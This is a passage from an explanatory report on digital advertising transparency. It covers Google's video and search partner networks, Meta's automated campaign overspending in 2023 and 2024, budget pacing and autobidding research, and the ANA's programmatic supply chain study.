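The viewability and audibility figures don't show whether the partner ads were what advertisers had paid for. By the industry standard, a video ad counts as viewable once half of it has been on screen for two seconds, so a silent ad in the corner of a page can qualify. The 78% audibility figure means that 22% of the ads were not audible, although Renaud explained part of this by noting that some campaigns also buy ads outside video players. The checking firms also depended on Google. DoubleVerify got its data through Google's data warehouse and acknowledged that it could not yet report on brand safety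 for partner sites in the same detail as for YouTube.

Renaud wrote that advertisers could opt out of partner sites "at any time". This was misleading for Video action campaigns, which aim for sales or sign-ups. From 30 September 2021, Google automatically included partner sites in new campaigns of this type and offered no setting to remove them. ISBA's *Summarising the Adalytics report on Google Video Partner Skippable in-stream ad inventory* (2023), written for British advertisers, repeats Google's advice that they could opt out by asking their Google representative or raising a support ticket. In April 2022, Google also put partner sites back into certain campaigns whose owners had opted out.

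Google denied reports that it had refunded advertisers. MediaPost's *Google, YouTube Wizardry Should Make Marketers 'Look Behind The Curtain'* reports a few goodwill credits of less than $1,000 each.

### Adult brands on children's channels

In 2019 Google agreed to pay $170 million to settle allegations by the US Federal Trade Commission and New York that YouTube had collected children's personal information without their parents' consent. YouTube promised to stop showing personalised ads on videos that the uploader or YouTube labels "made for kids".

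Adalytics' August 2023 report, *Are YouTube Advertisers Inadvertently Harvesting Data From Millions of Children?*, combined advertisers' campaign reports with ads that researchers collected by hand from YouTube's website and app. It found ads for Ford, Samsung, Procter & Gamble and many others on children's channels. In some campaigns aimed at adults, channels such as "CoComelon Nursery Rhymes & Kids Songs" ranked at the top for clicks. An automated bidder set to maximize clicks would tend to buy more ads on these channels, because it counts a toddler's tap the same as an adult's.

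Placement reports show directly that the ads ran on these channels, and Google didn't deny it. The more serious claim was that Google had personalised the ads, which would break its 2019 promise. Adalytics pressed it in a follow-up, *Is there evidence of behaviorally targeted / "personalized" ads*, which describes four test campaigns. Each buyer restricted the campaign to several hundred "made for kids" channels and chose audiences such as "Business Travelers" or "Motorcycle Enthusiasts". Google's reports showed that all the impressions were on those channels and matched them to those audiences.

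Google responded in *Understanding ads serving and reporting on YouTube channels* that the tests had two flaws. First, a children's channel can contain videos that are not labelled for children, and Google allows personalised ads on those. One channel in the tests had both "I'm a Little Teapot", which was labelled for children, and a hymn to Shiva, which was not. Second, Google can attach an audience label to a video instead of a viewer. A video can be labelled "Boating Enthusiasts" if related videos appeal to people who like boats, without Google using any data about the person watching.

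Google then ran six test configurations of its own. Audiences based on a viewer's history, such as people about to start a business, produced no impressions when the campaign was limited to individual videos labelled for children. Google said that no personalised ad ran on such a video in any of the tests.

Google's argument is stronger. Adalytics targeted channels and received reports that mixed both sorts of video, so its results fit either account. To distinguish between them, it would have had to target individual videos, as Google did. Adalytics also noted that almost none of the viewers were known parents, which seemed to rule out adults watching with their children, but Google doesn't report demographic information for children's videos. The charge is unproven, but Google has an interest in the outcome of its own tests, and no one independent has refuted the charge.

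Google's defence should still have bothered advertisers. Adalytics had suggested that Google was either tracking viewers of children's videos or selling "targeted" ads aimed at people it knew nothing about. Google denied the tracking and explained that some ads were targeted to videos, not people. A motorcycle company that chose "Motorcycle Enthusiasts" could therefore reach a four-year-old watching a cartoon, and its report would list that impression on the same line as one shown to a motorcyclist. Dan Taylor, Google's vice president of global ads, saw little wrong with this. In AdExchanger's *Google's Dan Taylor Responds To Calls For More Transparency*, he compared it to showing car ads during Saturday morning cartoons, where parents also see them.

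Taylor (2023), in *Our strict privacy standards around made for kids content*, wrote that Google had long offered advertisers a one-click way to opt out of "made for kids" videos, including in Performance Max. The setting did exist, under the name "content suitable for families", but evidently not every professional buyer knew of it or trusted it. One told Adalytics that they blocked new children's channels every week and found others the week after. Another had blocked topics such as "babies & toddlers", which is a different setting.

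One of the four test buyers had switched on the family-content exclusion, and the ads still ran on the listed channels. They may have run only on videos there that weren't labelled for children, as Google's account implies, but the buyer couldn't check because the buyer's report named only channels. Taylor told Digiday that Google issued no refunds after this report.

### Search ads and the missing list of sites

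Adalytics' November report, *Does a lack of transparency create brand safety concerns for search advertisers?*, began with a large company that had assumed its search ads ran only on google.com. They also ran on Google's network of search partners. Any site owner can add a free Google search box to a page, and when a visitor searches there, Google shows ads beside the results. Google charges the advertiser only for clicks, and site owners who have linked an advertising account get 51% of the revenue. The network also includes large retailers and YouTube itself.

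Google included search partners by default in every new search campaign. Advertisers could untick the box, but little in their reports would have prompted them to. Google published no list of partner sites. It showed each advertiser the total that went to partners and stated that it "doesn't provide information detailing the website where your ad was shown". Google also told advertisers that by creating a search campaign, they accepted that its policies met their own standards for image and reputation.

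Performance Max did not let advertisers opt out of search partners, so they could avoid them only by not using the campaign type. AdExchanger's *Adalytics Exposes An Alleged $10.5 Billion Black Hole* reports that two Fortune 500 companies stopped using it. Others could easily opt out of search partners in one campaign and still buy them through another. Arielle Garcia, a former executive at the agency UM, worried that brands would tell their agencies to opt out while the same agencies were "aggressively pushing dollars into PMax".

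Google would not provide a list, so Adalytics made one by searching web archives, mainly from October 2022 to October 2023, for a recognisable piece of code that the search box depends on. It found 51,280 sites that had carried the box, of which 36,612 showed signs of having had search ads at some point.

| Sites among the 36,612 | Number | How Adalytics classed them |
|---|---|---|
| Parked domains, which are unused addresses filled with links | about 21,454 | By the content of the page |
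| Likely piracy | over 2,200 | Over 1,000 copyright removals each from Google's search results |
| Likely pornography | 390 | Adult words on the site |
| Iranian addresses | at least 197 | Addresses ending in .ir |
| On the US Treasury's sanctions list | 4 | Named on the list |

Researchers then opened some of these sites, typed in searches and took screenshots. On the website of the Iranian Alloy Steel Company, which is under US sanctions, they saw ads for the US Army, the FBI and Apple. They also saw ads for BNP Paribas, a French bank that had paid $8.9 billion for conspiring to violate US sanctions. Links in ads for Disney, Tesco and the NBA contained labels such as "pmax", which suggests that the ads came from Performance Max campaigns.

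The company that prompted the research also found its ads on Breitbart, a right-wing news site that it said had been on its account-wide block list for years. Adalytics saw ads there for BMW and Uber too, which had both tried to keep their ads off the site. BMW told DW that it had begun an investigation. The likely cause is that Google did not extend account-wide exclusions to search partners until March 2024. Before then, a block list could work on YouTube and display sites but have no effect on partner sites.

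### How many ads ran there

Adalytics' method gives good evidence that the ads appeared on these sites, but it doesn't reliably show how often. Taylor said the firm made "wildly exaggerated claims", and Google objected that researchers had generated the placements on purpose. AdExchanger's reporters easily reproduced the placements, but also questioned how many people search for an ad verification company on a porn site.

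Some sites, however, ran searches that visitors hadn't asked for, so an ordinary visit could produce ads. When a visitor clicked anywhere on one Italian porn site, a new tab opened with a search for a student discount on *The Economist* and an ad for the magazine. AdExchanger's *Google Will Share Limited Search Partner Site Placement Info With Advertisers* describes the same thing happening on an Iranian porn site with searches for glasses and oil-change coupons. Google wouldn't tell AdExchanger how common this was.

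The largest figure in the coverage, $10.5 billion a year, needs the most caution. Adalytics had data on more than $1 billion of search advertising, of which 6.7% went to search partners and a related programme that places search ads on display sites. Applying that share to Google's 2022 search revenue of $162 billion gives roughly the published figure, but Adalytics warned that its sample was very likely unrepresentative. The figure also covers every partner, including respectable retailers. "No one is alleging all that money went to porn or Iran," Adalytics founder Krzysztof Franaszek told AdExchanger.

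Google reported in *Understanding ads serving & reporting on the Search Partner Network* that about 90% of partner impressions came from the 100 largest sites and apps, and less than 1% from sites with the free search box. Of the 30 sites Adalytics had named, those that Google then acted against for breaking its policies had 0.002% of partner impressions between May and November 2023. An advertiser with 100 million partner impressions would, on average, have had 2,000 on those sites and fewer than a million on all the sites with the search box.

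The 1% figure matters more than the 0.002% figure, which leaves out hundreds of porn sites and thousands of likely piracy sites that Adalytics counted but didn't name. All 36,612 sites on Adalytics' list carried the search box, so if Google's 1% figure is right, most of the network's traffic was on other sites. Google calculated both percentages from internal data and gave advertisers no site list, so they couldn't compare the averages with their own campaigns.

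Google also said it had found no advertising revenue shared with a sanctioned entity. Adalytics had not claimed that any was, because a site earns money only when someone clicks an ad, and most of the sites had no linked account to pay. Some advertisers were more concerned about other consequences. A former head of media at a financial company told Adalytics that the firm would have to alert its regulator about any ads on Iranian sites, however few.

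Microsoft sold ads on a similar network of partner sites for its Bing search engine. It also published no list of partners, but it told each advertiser every address where its ads had run. This suggests that Google could have reported the sites years earlier.

### From an opt-out to site reports

At first, in December 2023, Google would tell advertisers only whether their ads had run on the roughly 30 sites that Adalytics had named. A Google representative told one advertiser that the data went back only six weeks, too short a period for a company that wants to check several years. Google had disabled the search box on the adult sites in the report, but the watchdog group Check My Ads could still bring up ads on other adult sites.

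The same month, Google let advertisers exclude search partners from every type of campaign, including Performance Max, but only until 1 March 2024. Search Engine Land's *Google unveils major Search Partner Network update as it removes opt-out option* reports that three days later Google replaced this option by showing Performance Max advertisers which partner sites had run their ads and how often, and by extending account-wide exclusions to partner sites.

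In effect, advertisers gave up the option of leaving the network in exchange for being able to inspect it and block sites one at a time. That was more than they'd had in September 2023, when Taylor told AdExchanger there was nothing new to announce on Performance Max reporting. The media auditor Ebiquity called the change a step in the right direction but objected that the reports lacked clicks, cost and conversion value. An advertiser could see that a dubious site had shown its ad 4,000 times, but not how much, if anything, it had paid for those impressions.

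Many advertisers got little or no data even from this report. Search Engine Journal's *Google Ads Surfaces PMax Search Partner Domains In Placement Report* describes buyers whose reports were empty until February 2026, and others whose reports were still empty then. Google advises against using the report to judge performance, and its *Find or create placement reports for your Performance Max campaigns* explains that site owners can choose to appear under an anonymous label. Ordinary search and shopping campaigns got a site report only in August 2025, 17 months after Performance Max, according to Google's *Search Partner Network (SPN) Announcements*.

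Google also blocked ads on adult domains, and on 10 February 2026 it removed all parked domains from the network. Parked domains had made up more than half of Adalytics' list.

In February 2025 Adalytics reported that large brands' ads had appeared on ImgBB, a free image-hosting site that had carried child sexual abuse material. Two US senators, Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal, wrote to Google and Amazon, whose systems had placed ads there, and to DoubleVerify, IAS and two industry bodies that certify ad companies. Google held the brand safety seal of one of these bodies, the Trustworthy Accountability Group, when Adalytics found search ads on porn sites. Because anyone can upload a picture to an image host, a report that listed only sites would not have been enough, and advertisers would have needed to know the page.

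Two months later, Google began offering search partner block lists compiled by DoubleVerify, IAS and Zefr. Google says these firms have access to the whole network, which is a clear improvement on 2023, but the lists still work site by site.

### What an advertiser can do in late 2026

In June and July 2026 Google tested two checkboxes that let selected Performance Max buyers drop search partners and the Display Network. PPC Land's *Google lets some PMax advertisers switch off Search Partners and Display* reports that Google refused access to buyers at three agencies who asked for it. In October 2026 Google gave everyone spending caps, and a cap of 0% works as an opt-out.

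| | Search and Shopping campaigns | Performance Max |
|---|---|---|
| Leave search partners | Untick a box that is on by default | Cap the channel at 0% |
| See the partner sites | Since August 2025 | Since March 2024, though empty in many accounts until 2026 |
| Figures for each site | Impressions only | Impressions only |
| Cost and conversions | One total for all partners | One total for all partners |
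| Block a single site | Yes | Yes |

The decision to leave Google's search partner network depends on results as well as site safety. Google reported in December 2025 that advertisers with at least 5% of their spending on search partners typically got 11% more conversions, provided they were bidding for volume and not short of budget. PPC Land cites industry research that puts the return on partner ads 37% below that of ads on Google's own search pages. Both can be true, because the network may add conversions at a higher cost each.

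Advertisers who stayed have tended to spend more since Google made the changes. Kaitlin McGrew, who runs search advertising at the agency PMG, told reporters that the new reports and controls had already increased spending on Performance Max. Several of her clients moved money into it from Shopping campaigns after comparing the two, and their Performance Max budgets grew by an average of 10%.

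## Meta's automated campaigns and the overspending of 2023 and 2024

Google's customers mostly complained that they couldn't see where their money went, while some of Meta's complained that its system spent their money within hours, at prices they had told it not to pay. The biggest such failure came on Sunday 23 April 2023. In early 2024 buyers reported something similar in Advantage+ shopping campaigns, Meta's automated campaigns for online shops. Meta admitted to different things in each episode.

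### Three settings and one status

Meta sells ads on Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and Threads, and on other companies' apps through its Audience Network. Each campaign contains one or more ad sets, which are groups of ads with their own settings for audience, placement, schedule and often budget.

The shopping campaigns, which Meta launched in August 2022, removed most of those instructions. Meta's developer guide, *Advantage+ Shopping Campaigns*, allows one ad set per campaign and targeting only by geography. The shop names a country, sets a budget and supplies its ads, and the system tests up to 150 combinations of those ads.

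In 2025 Meta merged these campaigns with its ordinary ones. Advertisers now fill in one form, and three settings determine whether the campaign counts as Advantage+.

| Setting | What keeps it on | What turns it off |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | One budget for the whole campaign, with a bid strategy that Meta supports | Separate budgets for the ad sets |
| Audience | At least one ad set leaves the audience open or treats the advertiser's choices as suggestions | Firm limits on age, gender or customer list in every ad set |
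| Placement | No ad set picks or excludes placements | A single exclusion in a single ad set |

All three have to be on, so if the mattress shop excludes the Audience Network from one ad set, the whole campaign loses its Advantage+ status, even though its budget and audience haven't changed. The shop could keep the status by excluding the Audience Network for its entire account, because account-level exclusions don't affect it, according to Meta's *Advantage+ Campaign Experience for Sales, App, and Leads*.

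It isn't clear that losing the status itself hurts performance. Meta refers to "associated performance benefits", but also tells advertisers that a manual campaign rebuilt with the same settings will perform much as before. Jon Loomer, in his guide for advertisers, *Advantage+ Campaign Creation*, doubts that there is any "magic dust" in the status. He thinks Meta uses it, and a score it gives each campaign, to encourage people to keep the defaults. If he is right, the shop loses only the Audience Network and a label.

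The status also doesn't limit what the shop pays for an order. Meta accepts four bid strategies in these campaigns and recommends the one without a cap, which gets as many results as it can for the budget. An advertiser can instead choose a cap on average cost, a cap on the bid or a minimum ROAS. If the advertiser follows Meta's recommendation, only the budget limits spending.

### How a system spreads a daily budget

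Meta's *Budgets* defines a daily budget as the average an advertiser is willing to spend each day, and allows up to 25% more on days with better opportunities. A shop with a $1,000 budget can therefore spend $1,250 on a good day. Jon Loomer's *Increased Budget Flexibility* reproduces a notice from Meta that raises the margin to 75%, with a weekly ceiling of seven times the daily budget. Under that rule the shop could spend $1,750 in one day but no more than $7,000 in the week.

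If the software spent the $1,000 as fast as it could, it might finish before breakfast and miss everyone who shops in the evening. Engineers call the solution pacing. Meta doesn't publish its own code, but Chen (2025), in *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising*, sets out the usual method:

1. The software forecasts how many suitable auctions will take place in each quarter-hour of the day.
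2. It divides the budget in proportion. If 2% of the auctions fall between 8:00 and 8:15 in the evening, that quarter-hour gets $20. If 0.1% fall between 4:00 and 4:15 in the morning, that one gets $1.
3. Every minute or so, it compares what the campaign has spent with what it should have spent.
4. If the campaign is ahead, the software lowers all its bids. If the campaign is behind, it raises them.

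A simple version of the last step is

new bid = old bid × e^(k × (1 − actual spending ÷ planned spending))

where k sets how strongly the software reacts. Suppose the shop has spent $30 where the plan allowed $20, and k is 0.2. The exponent is −0.1, so a $1.00 bid falls to about 90 cents. Chen's full version also reacts to the gap that has built up so far and to how fast it is changing.

A cost cap adds a second limit, on the average price of an order. Chen describes one way to enforce it:

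highest bid per order = money left ÷ orders still needed

With a $1,000 budget and a $50 cap, the shop needs 20 orders. If it has spent $400 by noon and has 10 orders, it has $600 for the other 10 and can bid up to $60 for each. If it has only five orders, it has $600 for 15 and can bid no more than $40. The software then uses the lower of this figure and the bid from the pacing rule.

This works well against gradual drift but badly against a sudden failure. Suppose the system starts to overrate everyone's chance of buying and spends $300 without a single order. The shop still needs 20 orders and has $700 left, so the highest bid falls only 30%, from $50 to $35. The software also can't immediately tell whether the ads are failing or the orders are just late, because Meta charges for an impression at once, while a customer may take a day to decide on a mattress. Meta's *Bid Strategy* warns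 advertisers that Meta does not guarantee adherence to a cost cap.

Both limits act through the bid, so both can fail when the bidder fails. Throttling instead makes the campaign skip some auctions, without changing the bid. The software enters each auction with a probability p. When spending runs ahead of plan, it might cut p by 10%, then cut it again at the next check, until the campaign enters hardly any auctions. It needs only the amount spent, which is available almost immediately when the platform charges by the impression. Throttling can therefore still respond to overspending when a faulty bidder offers ten times the normal price.

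Chen recommends throttling as a guardrail on top of automated bidding, for moments when the bidder is unstable or data arrive late. In one example, throttling starts when a campaign has used 80% of its allowance for the period and gets stricter as spending nears the limit. It can also react to a burst of traffic that lasts a few seconds, whereas a bidder typically updates every 30 seconds to a few minutes. Meta's *Pacing and Scheduling* describes a different method, standard pacing, in which Meta enters an ad into "every relevant auction" and adjusts the bid over the day.

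### Sunday, 23 April 2023

Between about 2 and 8 a.m. Eastern time, campaigns that usually spent almost nothing at those hours began spending heavily. AdExchanger's *More Than A Bug?* drew on accounts of the failure from more than ten brands and agencies. Most of the money went to Facebook and the Audience Network, which Meta shut down during the day, and relatively little to Instagram. Buyers paid very high CPMs for nearly worthless impressions. Search Engine Land's *A catastrophic Meta bug caused overspending, higher-than-average CPA's* reported that the average cost of a conversion had nearly tripled.

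The best account of the cause is second-hand. In AdExchanger's *This Is What Caused Meta's Overspending Glitch*, four advertisers said Meta's sales representatives had blamed the problem at least partly on web-to-app optimisation, a product for advertisers with both a website and an app. That doesn't explain why Meta's cost caps stopped working at the same time, a failure that made the glitch disastrous for many online shops.

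These shops set their daily budgets at 10 or 20 times what they expected to spend and relied on a tight cost cap to hold spending down. This was sensible while the cap worked. If a film star praised a shop's pillowcases on television and many orders came in at $20 each, the shop wanted Meta to keep buying ads. One advertiser with a $50,000 daily budget usually spent $2,000 to $3,000 on a Sunday, but by 9 a.m. on Sunday 23 April it had spent $60,000, with almost no conversions or site traffic.

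Pacing seems to have failed along with the caps, since a $50,000 daily budget should be mostly unspent before breakfast. The daily ceiling may have been the only limit that held. An agency executive told AdExchanger that Meta could spend up to 125% of a daily budget, or $62,500 here, so the $60,000 was within the rules. The daily budget didn't depend on the bidder, but the advertiser had set it at a level the business could afford only if the ads were working.

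Other reports seem inconsistent with a ceiling of 125%. AdExchanger first reported campaigns spending more than double their daily caps, and Search Engine Land reported spending of up to four times the daily budget. Either the ceiling also failed in some accounts, or some buyers were comparing the total with their normal spending rather than with their budgets.

Nobody outside Meta knows the total loss. AdExchanger cited estimates in the tens of millions of dollars and suggested refunds might reach $100 million, but it extrapolated from about a dozen advertisers to the thousands of accounts that might have been affected. Individual losses ranged from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands. Small firms were hurt most because they expected sales to cover the bill, and many had neither the sales nor the cash to pay it.

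In a one-sentence statement to AdExchanger, Meta acknowledged that a technical issue, since resolved, had affected ad delivery for some advertisers. It posted a longer message in a group for Facebook advertisers, and a member, Curt Maly, passed it to Search Engine Land. In that message, Meta apologised for "higher variability in spend and delivery", blamed "a problem with an automated system" and said it was looking into refunds. It said the problem began at 1 a.m. Pacific time, two hours later than the buyers had said.

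Two agency heads showed AdExchanger emails in which Meta's account staff implied that refunds would be partial. Meta would probably repay what it had overspent in the affected hours, but not the cost of impressions that had stayed within the caps, even if they had led to few sales. Meta confirmed the date, the platforms and the failure of an automated system, but the web-to-app explanation, the reports of broken caps and all the dollar figures come from advertisers.

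Some of Meta's errors have cost it money, which is some reason to doubt that the errors that earn it money are deliberate. AdExchanger's *Meta's Ad Platform Glitches Spur Q4 Angst* reports that shortly before the 2022 holiday season, some campaigns were stuck at their small test budgets and new ones were set to switch off after a month. Milo McMahon, who runs an advertising consultancy, took this as evidence that Meta did not "have control over the beast".

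### The complaints of 2024

On 14 February 2024, RC Williams of the marketing agency 1-800-D2C checked the Advantage+ shopping campaigns he was running for two clients. Each had spent about 75% of its daily budget within a couple of hours. Williams told The Verge (*Meta's 'set it and forget it' AI ad tools are misfiring*, 2024) that the cost per 1,000 impressions (CPM) had risen from under $28 to roughly $250 and that the ads had brought in almost no revenue. At those prices, $750 buys 3,000 impressions instead of nearly 27,000.

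Williams said the campaigns repeatedly overspent in the following weeks and exceeded their cost caps. In early April the agency went back to building campaigns by hand, which took 10 to 20 minutes longer per campaign. Aniruddha Mishra of the agency Node Media also stopped using Advantage+ for a couple of clients, though he said it had worked so well in 2023 that most clients had put 50% to 70% of their budgets into it.

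Later that year, six media buyers described their losses in Marketing Brew's *'It can crush our business'*. They complained about Meta's automated ad tools in general, not just the shopping campaigns.

| Buyer | When | What the buyer reported |
|---|---|---|
| Ashvin Melwani, Obvi (supplements) | March 2024 | Hourly spending on three campaigns nearly quadrupled late in the day, $9,200 over budget |
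| The same | A few weeks later | A campaign that usually spent $280 an hour spent $6,000 in one hour |
| David Herrmann, consultant | June 2024 | A fault in campaigns that used Meta's Shops feature, with possible losses of $300,000 to $400,000 across clients |
| Harry Delmege, MHI Media | August 2024 | A fashion brand's ads moved from young people on Instagram to over-65s on Facebook, at a cost in the high five figures |

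Marketing Brew could not verify Herrmann's figures, and Delmege didn't know whether he had seen a bug or a deliberate change. These accounts can't show how common the problem was, because journalists looking for unhappy buyers will find them. Meta's status page, which is better evidence on that point, listed at least a dozen disruptions to the ad tools between late May and the article's publication, four of which Meta classed as major.

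Meta admitted less in 2024 than in 2023. According to Williams, it told him there had been a bug on 14 February, without saying what it was, and refunded the agency almost a month later, after several requests. In April, spokesperson Kash Ayodele told The Verge that Meta had fixed "a few technical issues" and that the system worked as expected for the vast majority of advertisers. He was referring to the ad platform as a whole, not Advantage+ in particular. He later told Marketing Brew that Meta had reduced the number of disruptions since the previous year. Meta has not confirmed that Advantage+ ignored any advertiser's cost cap.

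Herrmann kept buying anyway. For the amounts his clients spend, he said, "there's no other place to go but Meta".

### Whether such swings need a fault

Most of these buyers assumed something had broken. In theory, automated bidders can also produce wild prices while working as designed. Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions*, study a simple bidder that multiplies its value for each item by one number, m. The bidder raises m when it is beating its target and lowers m when it is falling short.

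One of their examples has only two bidders and two items, sold in second-price auctions. Say that each bidder values its favourite item at $2 and the other at $1. If both use the same m, each wins its favourite by bidding 2m against the rival's m, and pays m. Each bidder's only instruction is to pay no more than its items are worth, so it has 2 − m dollars to spare. After every round it updates:

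new m = m × e^(η × (2 − m))

This is much like the pacing rule, with η in place of k as the strength of the reaction. The items and the bidders' values stay the same in every round. If η is small, m settles at 2 and each bidder pays exactly what its item is worth. If η is about 1.1, m can jump between 1 and 3 forever. With η at 1.5 and a starting price of $1.00, the next prices are $4.48, $0.11, $1.85, $2.32, $1.44 and $3.34, and no repeating pattern appears. From about 1.61, the paper proves that the system is formally chaotic, meaning that some starting points have paths that keep separating and coming back together forever.

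The chaos in this example depends on bidders reacting strongly, which engineers can avoid. But the paper also studies bidders that adjust continuously, for which step size doesn't matter. With enough bidders and carefully chosen items, they can imitate Chua's circuit, an electronic circuit known for chaotic behaviour, to any desired accuracy.

The paper's model differs greatly from Meta's auctions. Its bidders have no budgets, whereas a real campaign's pacing lowers its bids as the money runs out. The paper also uses markets chosen to produce the effect. In the two-bidder example, the chaos disappears if the bidders never let m fall below 1, which is a sensible rule for them, but prices still alternate between two values.

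Chaos is a poor explanation for what happened in April 2023, when cost caps failed in many accounts on the same morning and Meta found a fault. It more plausibly explains some of the 2024 complaints, in which prices jumped for weeks in some accounts and not in others while Meta insisted that the system was working. Unstable bidders would produce roughly this pattern. An intermittent bug or a run of bad predictions would look much the same, though, and advertisers can't see the bids they would need to identify the cause.

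Unstable prices don't always cost money in the long run. In the two-bidder example, the seller's average revenue and the bidders' total value are the same as in a market with stable prices. In another example, with one bidder and minimum prices, both are much lower. Even in the two-bidder example, an advertiser that runs out of cash in a bad hour misses the good ones. A limiter that tracks only spending would help that advertiser whether the cause was chaotic prices or a bug.

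### Fewer exclusions and more defaults

While Google was adding controls to Performance Max, Meta was removing some of its own. On 21 January 2025 it removed detailed targeting exclusions, which had let advertisers keep their ads from people with certain interests or other traits. Rijo reports that Meta justified the change by saying campaigns performed 22% better without the exclusions. From September 2025 Meta also turned on dynamic media by default in catalogue ads, which lets the system choose between a product's pictures and videos.

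The October 2025 change went further, because it affected choices that advertisers had already made. Mobile Marketing Reads' *Meta tightens ad API rules, expands AI-driven targeting with new placement flexibility* describes a feature that, from 8 October, let Meta spend up to 5% of a budget on placements the advertiser had excluded if the system predicted better results there. Rijo dates the 5% default to 16 October. If a shop with a $1,000 daily budget had excluded the Audience Network, Meta could now spend up to $50 a day there.

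Meta has a reasonable argument for this. An excluded placement produces no data, so an advertiser who ruled it out years ago never learns whether that was a mistake. Social Media Today likewise describes the purpose as testing alternatives to the exclusions. But advertisers exclude placements for reasons other than price. A bank may not want its name in a gambling app however cheap the clicks are, and the system's prediction of results doesn't account for that.

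The older shopping campaigns also let a shop cap the share of its budget that went to existing customers. Like people who search for a shop's own name, these customers may well buy without seeing an ad. Meta warned that a low cap could raise the cost per conversion, which is probably true because the cap limits spending on the easiest sales.

Patel (2026) confirms in *ASC and AAC deprecation MAPI V25.0*, a post on Meta's developer blog, that the new Advantage+ campaigns don't have this cap. Meta planned to pause all remaining older campaigns with the next version of its software interface, expected in September 2026. Meta presents the change as a move to an "automation-first" setup that gives everyone its latest products.

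Meta offers a way to rebuild the cap. The shop makes one ad set for existing customers, with a fixed daily spending limit, and a second that excludes them. Because only one ad set has to leave the audience open, the campaign should keep its Advantage+ status. The limit must be in dollars rather than a percentage, so the shop has to change it whenever the budget changes. Moving an old campaign to the new structure also sends it back to the learning stage, in which the system relearns how to bid, and Meta says this is unavoidable.

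## Open-web ad buying: the 2023 industry study and the 2026 Trade Desk dispute

Google and Meta each keep nearly all the records of campaigns on their own platforms. On the open web, meaning sites, apps and streaming television outside the big platforms, several companies take part in each sale and each keeps its own records. Many advertisers couldn't get the records of ads they had paid for, which would have let them check one company's figures against another's.

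### Where one dollar goes

If the mattress shop wants to advertise on news sites and in weather apps, its money usually goes to an agency and then to a DSP, which keeps a fee for its platform and adds charges for audience data and other tools. The DSP bids in an exchange that works for the sellers, called a supply-side platform. If the shop wins, the exchange takes a cut and pays the rest to the site or app. A verification firm such as DoubleVerify may also check the ad by putting code in it.

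The Association of National Advertisers (ANA), a US trade body, has tracked open-web ad spending since 2023. The table shows where an average dollar went in the first quarter of 2026, according to ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026). ANA ranked advertisers by the share of their money that bought ads of acceptable quality, then split them in half. The figures exclude agency fees.

| Where the money went | Better half | Weaker half | Who holds the record |
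|---|---|---|---|
| DSP's platform fee | 6.6¢ | 8.2¢ | DSP |
| Audience data | 3.4¢ | 5.0¢ | DSP and the data seller |
| Other DSP charges | 4.3¢ | 4.5¢ | DSP |
| Exchange's fee | 12.8¢ | 11.8¢ | Exchange, and the DSP if the exchange discloses it |
| Ads that the verification firm couldn't measure | 8.1¢ | 21.4¢ | DSP and verification firm |
| Ads that were not viewable | 9.3¢ | 16.0¢ | Verification firm |
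| Bots and other invalid traffic | 0.5¢ | 0.2¢ | Verification firm |
| Made-for-advertising sites | 1.1¢ | 0.8¢ | DSP, with an outside list of such sites |
| Ads that passed every test | 54.0¢ | 32.1¢ | Nobody, until someone matches the records |

The site's owner knows what it received and the verification firm knows whether the ad appeared on screen, but neither knows what the ad cost the shop. The shop gets an invoice and a summary, often through its agency. To work out the last row, someone has to get log-level data (a file with one line per impression) from both the DSP and the verification firm and match the lines.

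### What 21 advertisers found

The ANA began its *Programmatic Media Supply Chain Transparency Study* for its members in April 2021 and published the full results in December 2023. The data covered 21 advertisers, which spent $123 million on 35.5 billion impressions between September 2022 and January 2023, or about $3.46 per thousand impressions.

Of every dollar that entered a demand-side platform (DSP), 29 cents went to transaction costs, mainly DSP and exchange fees. Another 35 cents bought ads that were unviewable, unmeasurable, shown to bots or placed on made-for-advertising sites. The remaining 36 cents paid for ads that reached consumers as advertisers intended.

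The study also found that advertisers had difficulty getting their own data. Sixty-seven companies wanted to take part, but only 44 got through the legal work and 21 ended up in the study. The other 46 dropped out because of legal and other obstacles to getting their log data from DSPs, exchanges and verification firms. According to Digital Content Next, a trade body for publishers, only 52% of the original 67 had contracts that gave them direct access to their DSP data.

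Three leading DSPs, The Trade Desk, Amazon and Yahoo, also did not participate. Google's DSP took no active part either, but the researchers got its logs from advertisers and their agencies. Five exchanges, including Google's, declined or could not provide data in time. ANA was still confident that the results held for the wider market, though it had no data from the missing companies to test this.

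The 36 cents understates how much of an advertiser's dollar is useful, though it is often cited as that share. The 29 cents pays for services that an advertiser needs to bid on thousands of sites at once, and an ad that the verification firm couldn't measure may still have been visible. ANA estimated that advertisers could save about a quarter of their spending, or $22 billion a year worldwide, which is less than the other 64 cents of each dollar.

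About $10 billion of the $22 billion estimate came from made-for-advertising sites. ANA first put the figure for these sites at $13 billion by applying the study's 15% share to the whole $88 billion open-web market. It later excluded streaming television, which has no such sites. Both figures are extrapolated from purchases worth about 0.14% of the market, so the $22 billion is best read as a rough guess.

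### Why the cheapest ads led to made-for-advertising sites

A made-for-advertising (MFA) site exists mainly to show many ads to visitors it has bought cheaply, often through clickbait. A typical page might be a slideshow about celebrity houses with an ad beside every picture. The visitors can be real people, so MFA differs from bot traffic.

MFA sites took 15% of the money in the 2023 study but supplied 21% of the impressions. They therefore cost about $2.47 per thousand, against $3.73 for everything else, a discount of about a third. Cheapness alone doesn't explain their success, since buyers also checked quality. But MFA sites do well on the quality checks that buyers use most. Marketing Report's *ANA Programmatic Supply Chain Study*, a column from the publisher DPG Media, describes their space as cheap and viewable, with a lot of clutter and little advertising value. (DPG competes for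 the same budgets, but the description fits ANA's numbers.)

Suppose the mattress shop judges its agency by the cost of a thousand viewable impressions. A news site charges $5.00 per thousand impressions, and 60% of its ads are viewable, so a thousand viewable impressions cost $8.33. An MFA site charges $2.50, and 80% of its ads are viewable because they surround every picture, so a thousand viewable impressions cost $3.13. Bidding software with this goal will keep moving money to the MFA site, and the agency's report will show an improvement each month. The metric doesn't measure how many other ads are on the page or how little attention visitors give any of them.

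The bidding software followed its instructions, but those instructions set the wrong goal. The Association of National Advertisers so assigned much of the blame to advertisers who put low cost ahead of value, and warned them to expect higher prices if they stopped buying ads on made-for-advertising sites.

Paying more did not by itself keep ads off low-quality sites. Many advertisers buy through private marketplaces, which are auctions open only to invited buyers, because they expect better sites there. ANA found that 14% of spending in these marketplaces went to MFA sites, almost the same as the overall share. Private marketplaces with more than 500 sites offered about the same quality as open auctions at twice the price.

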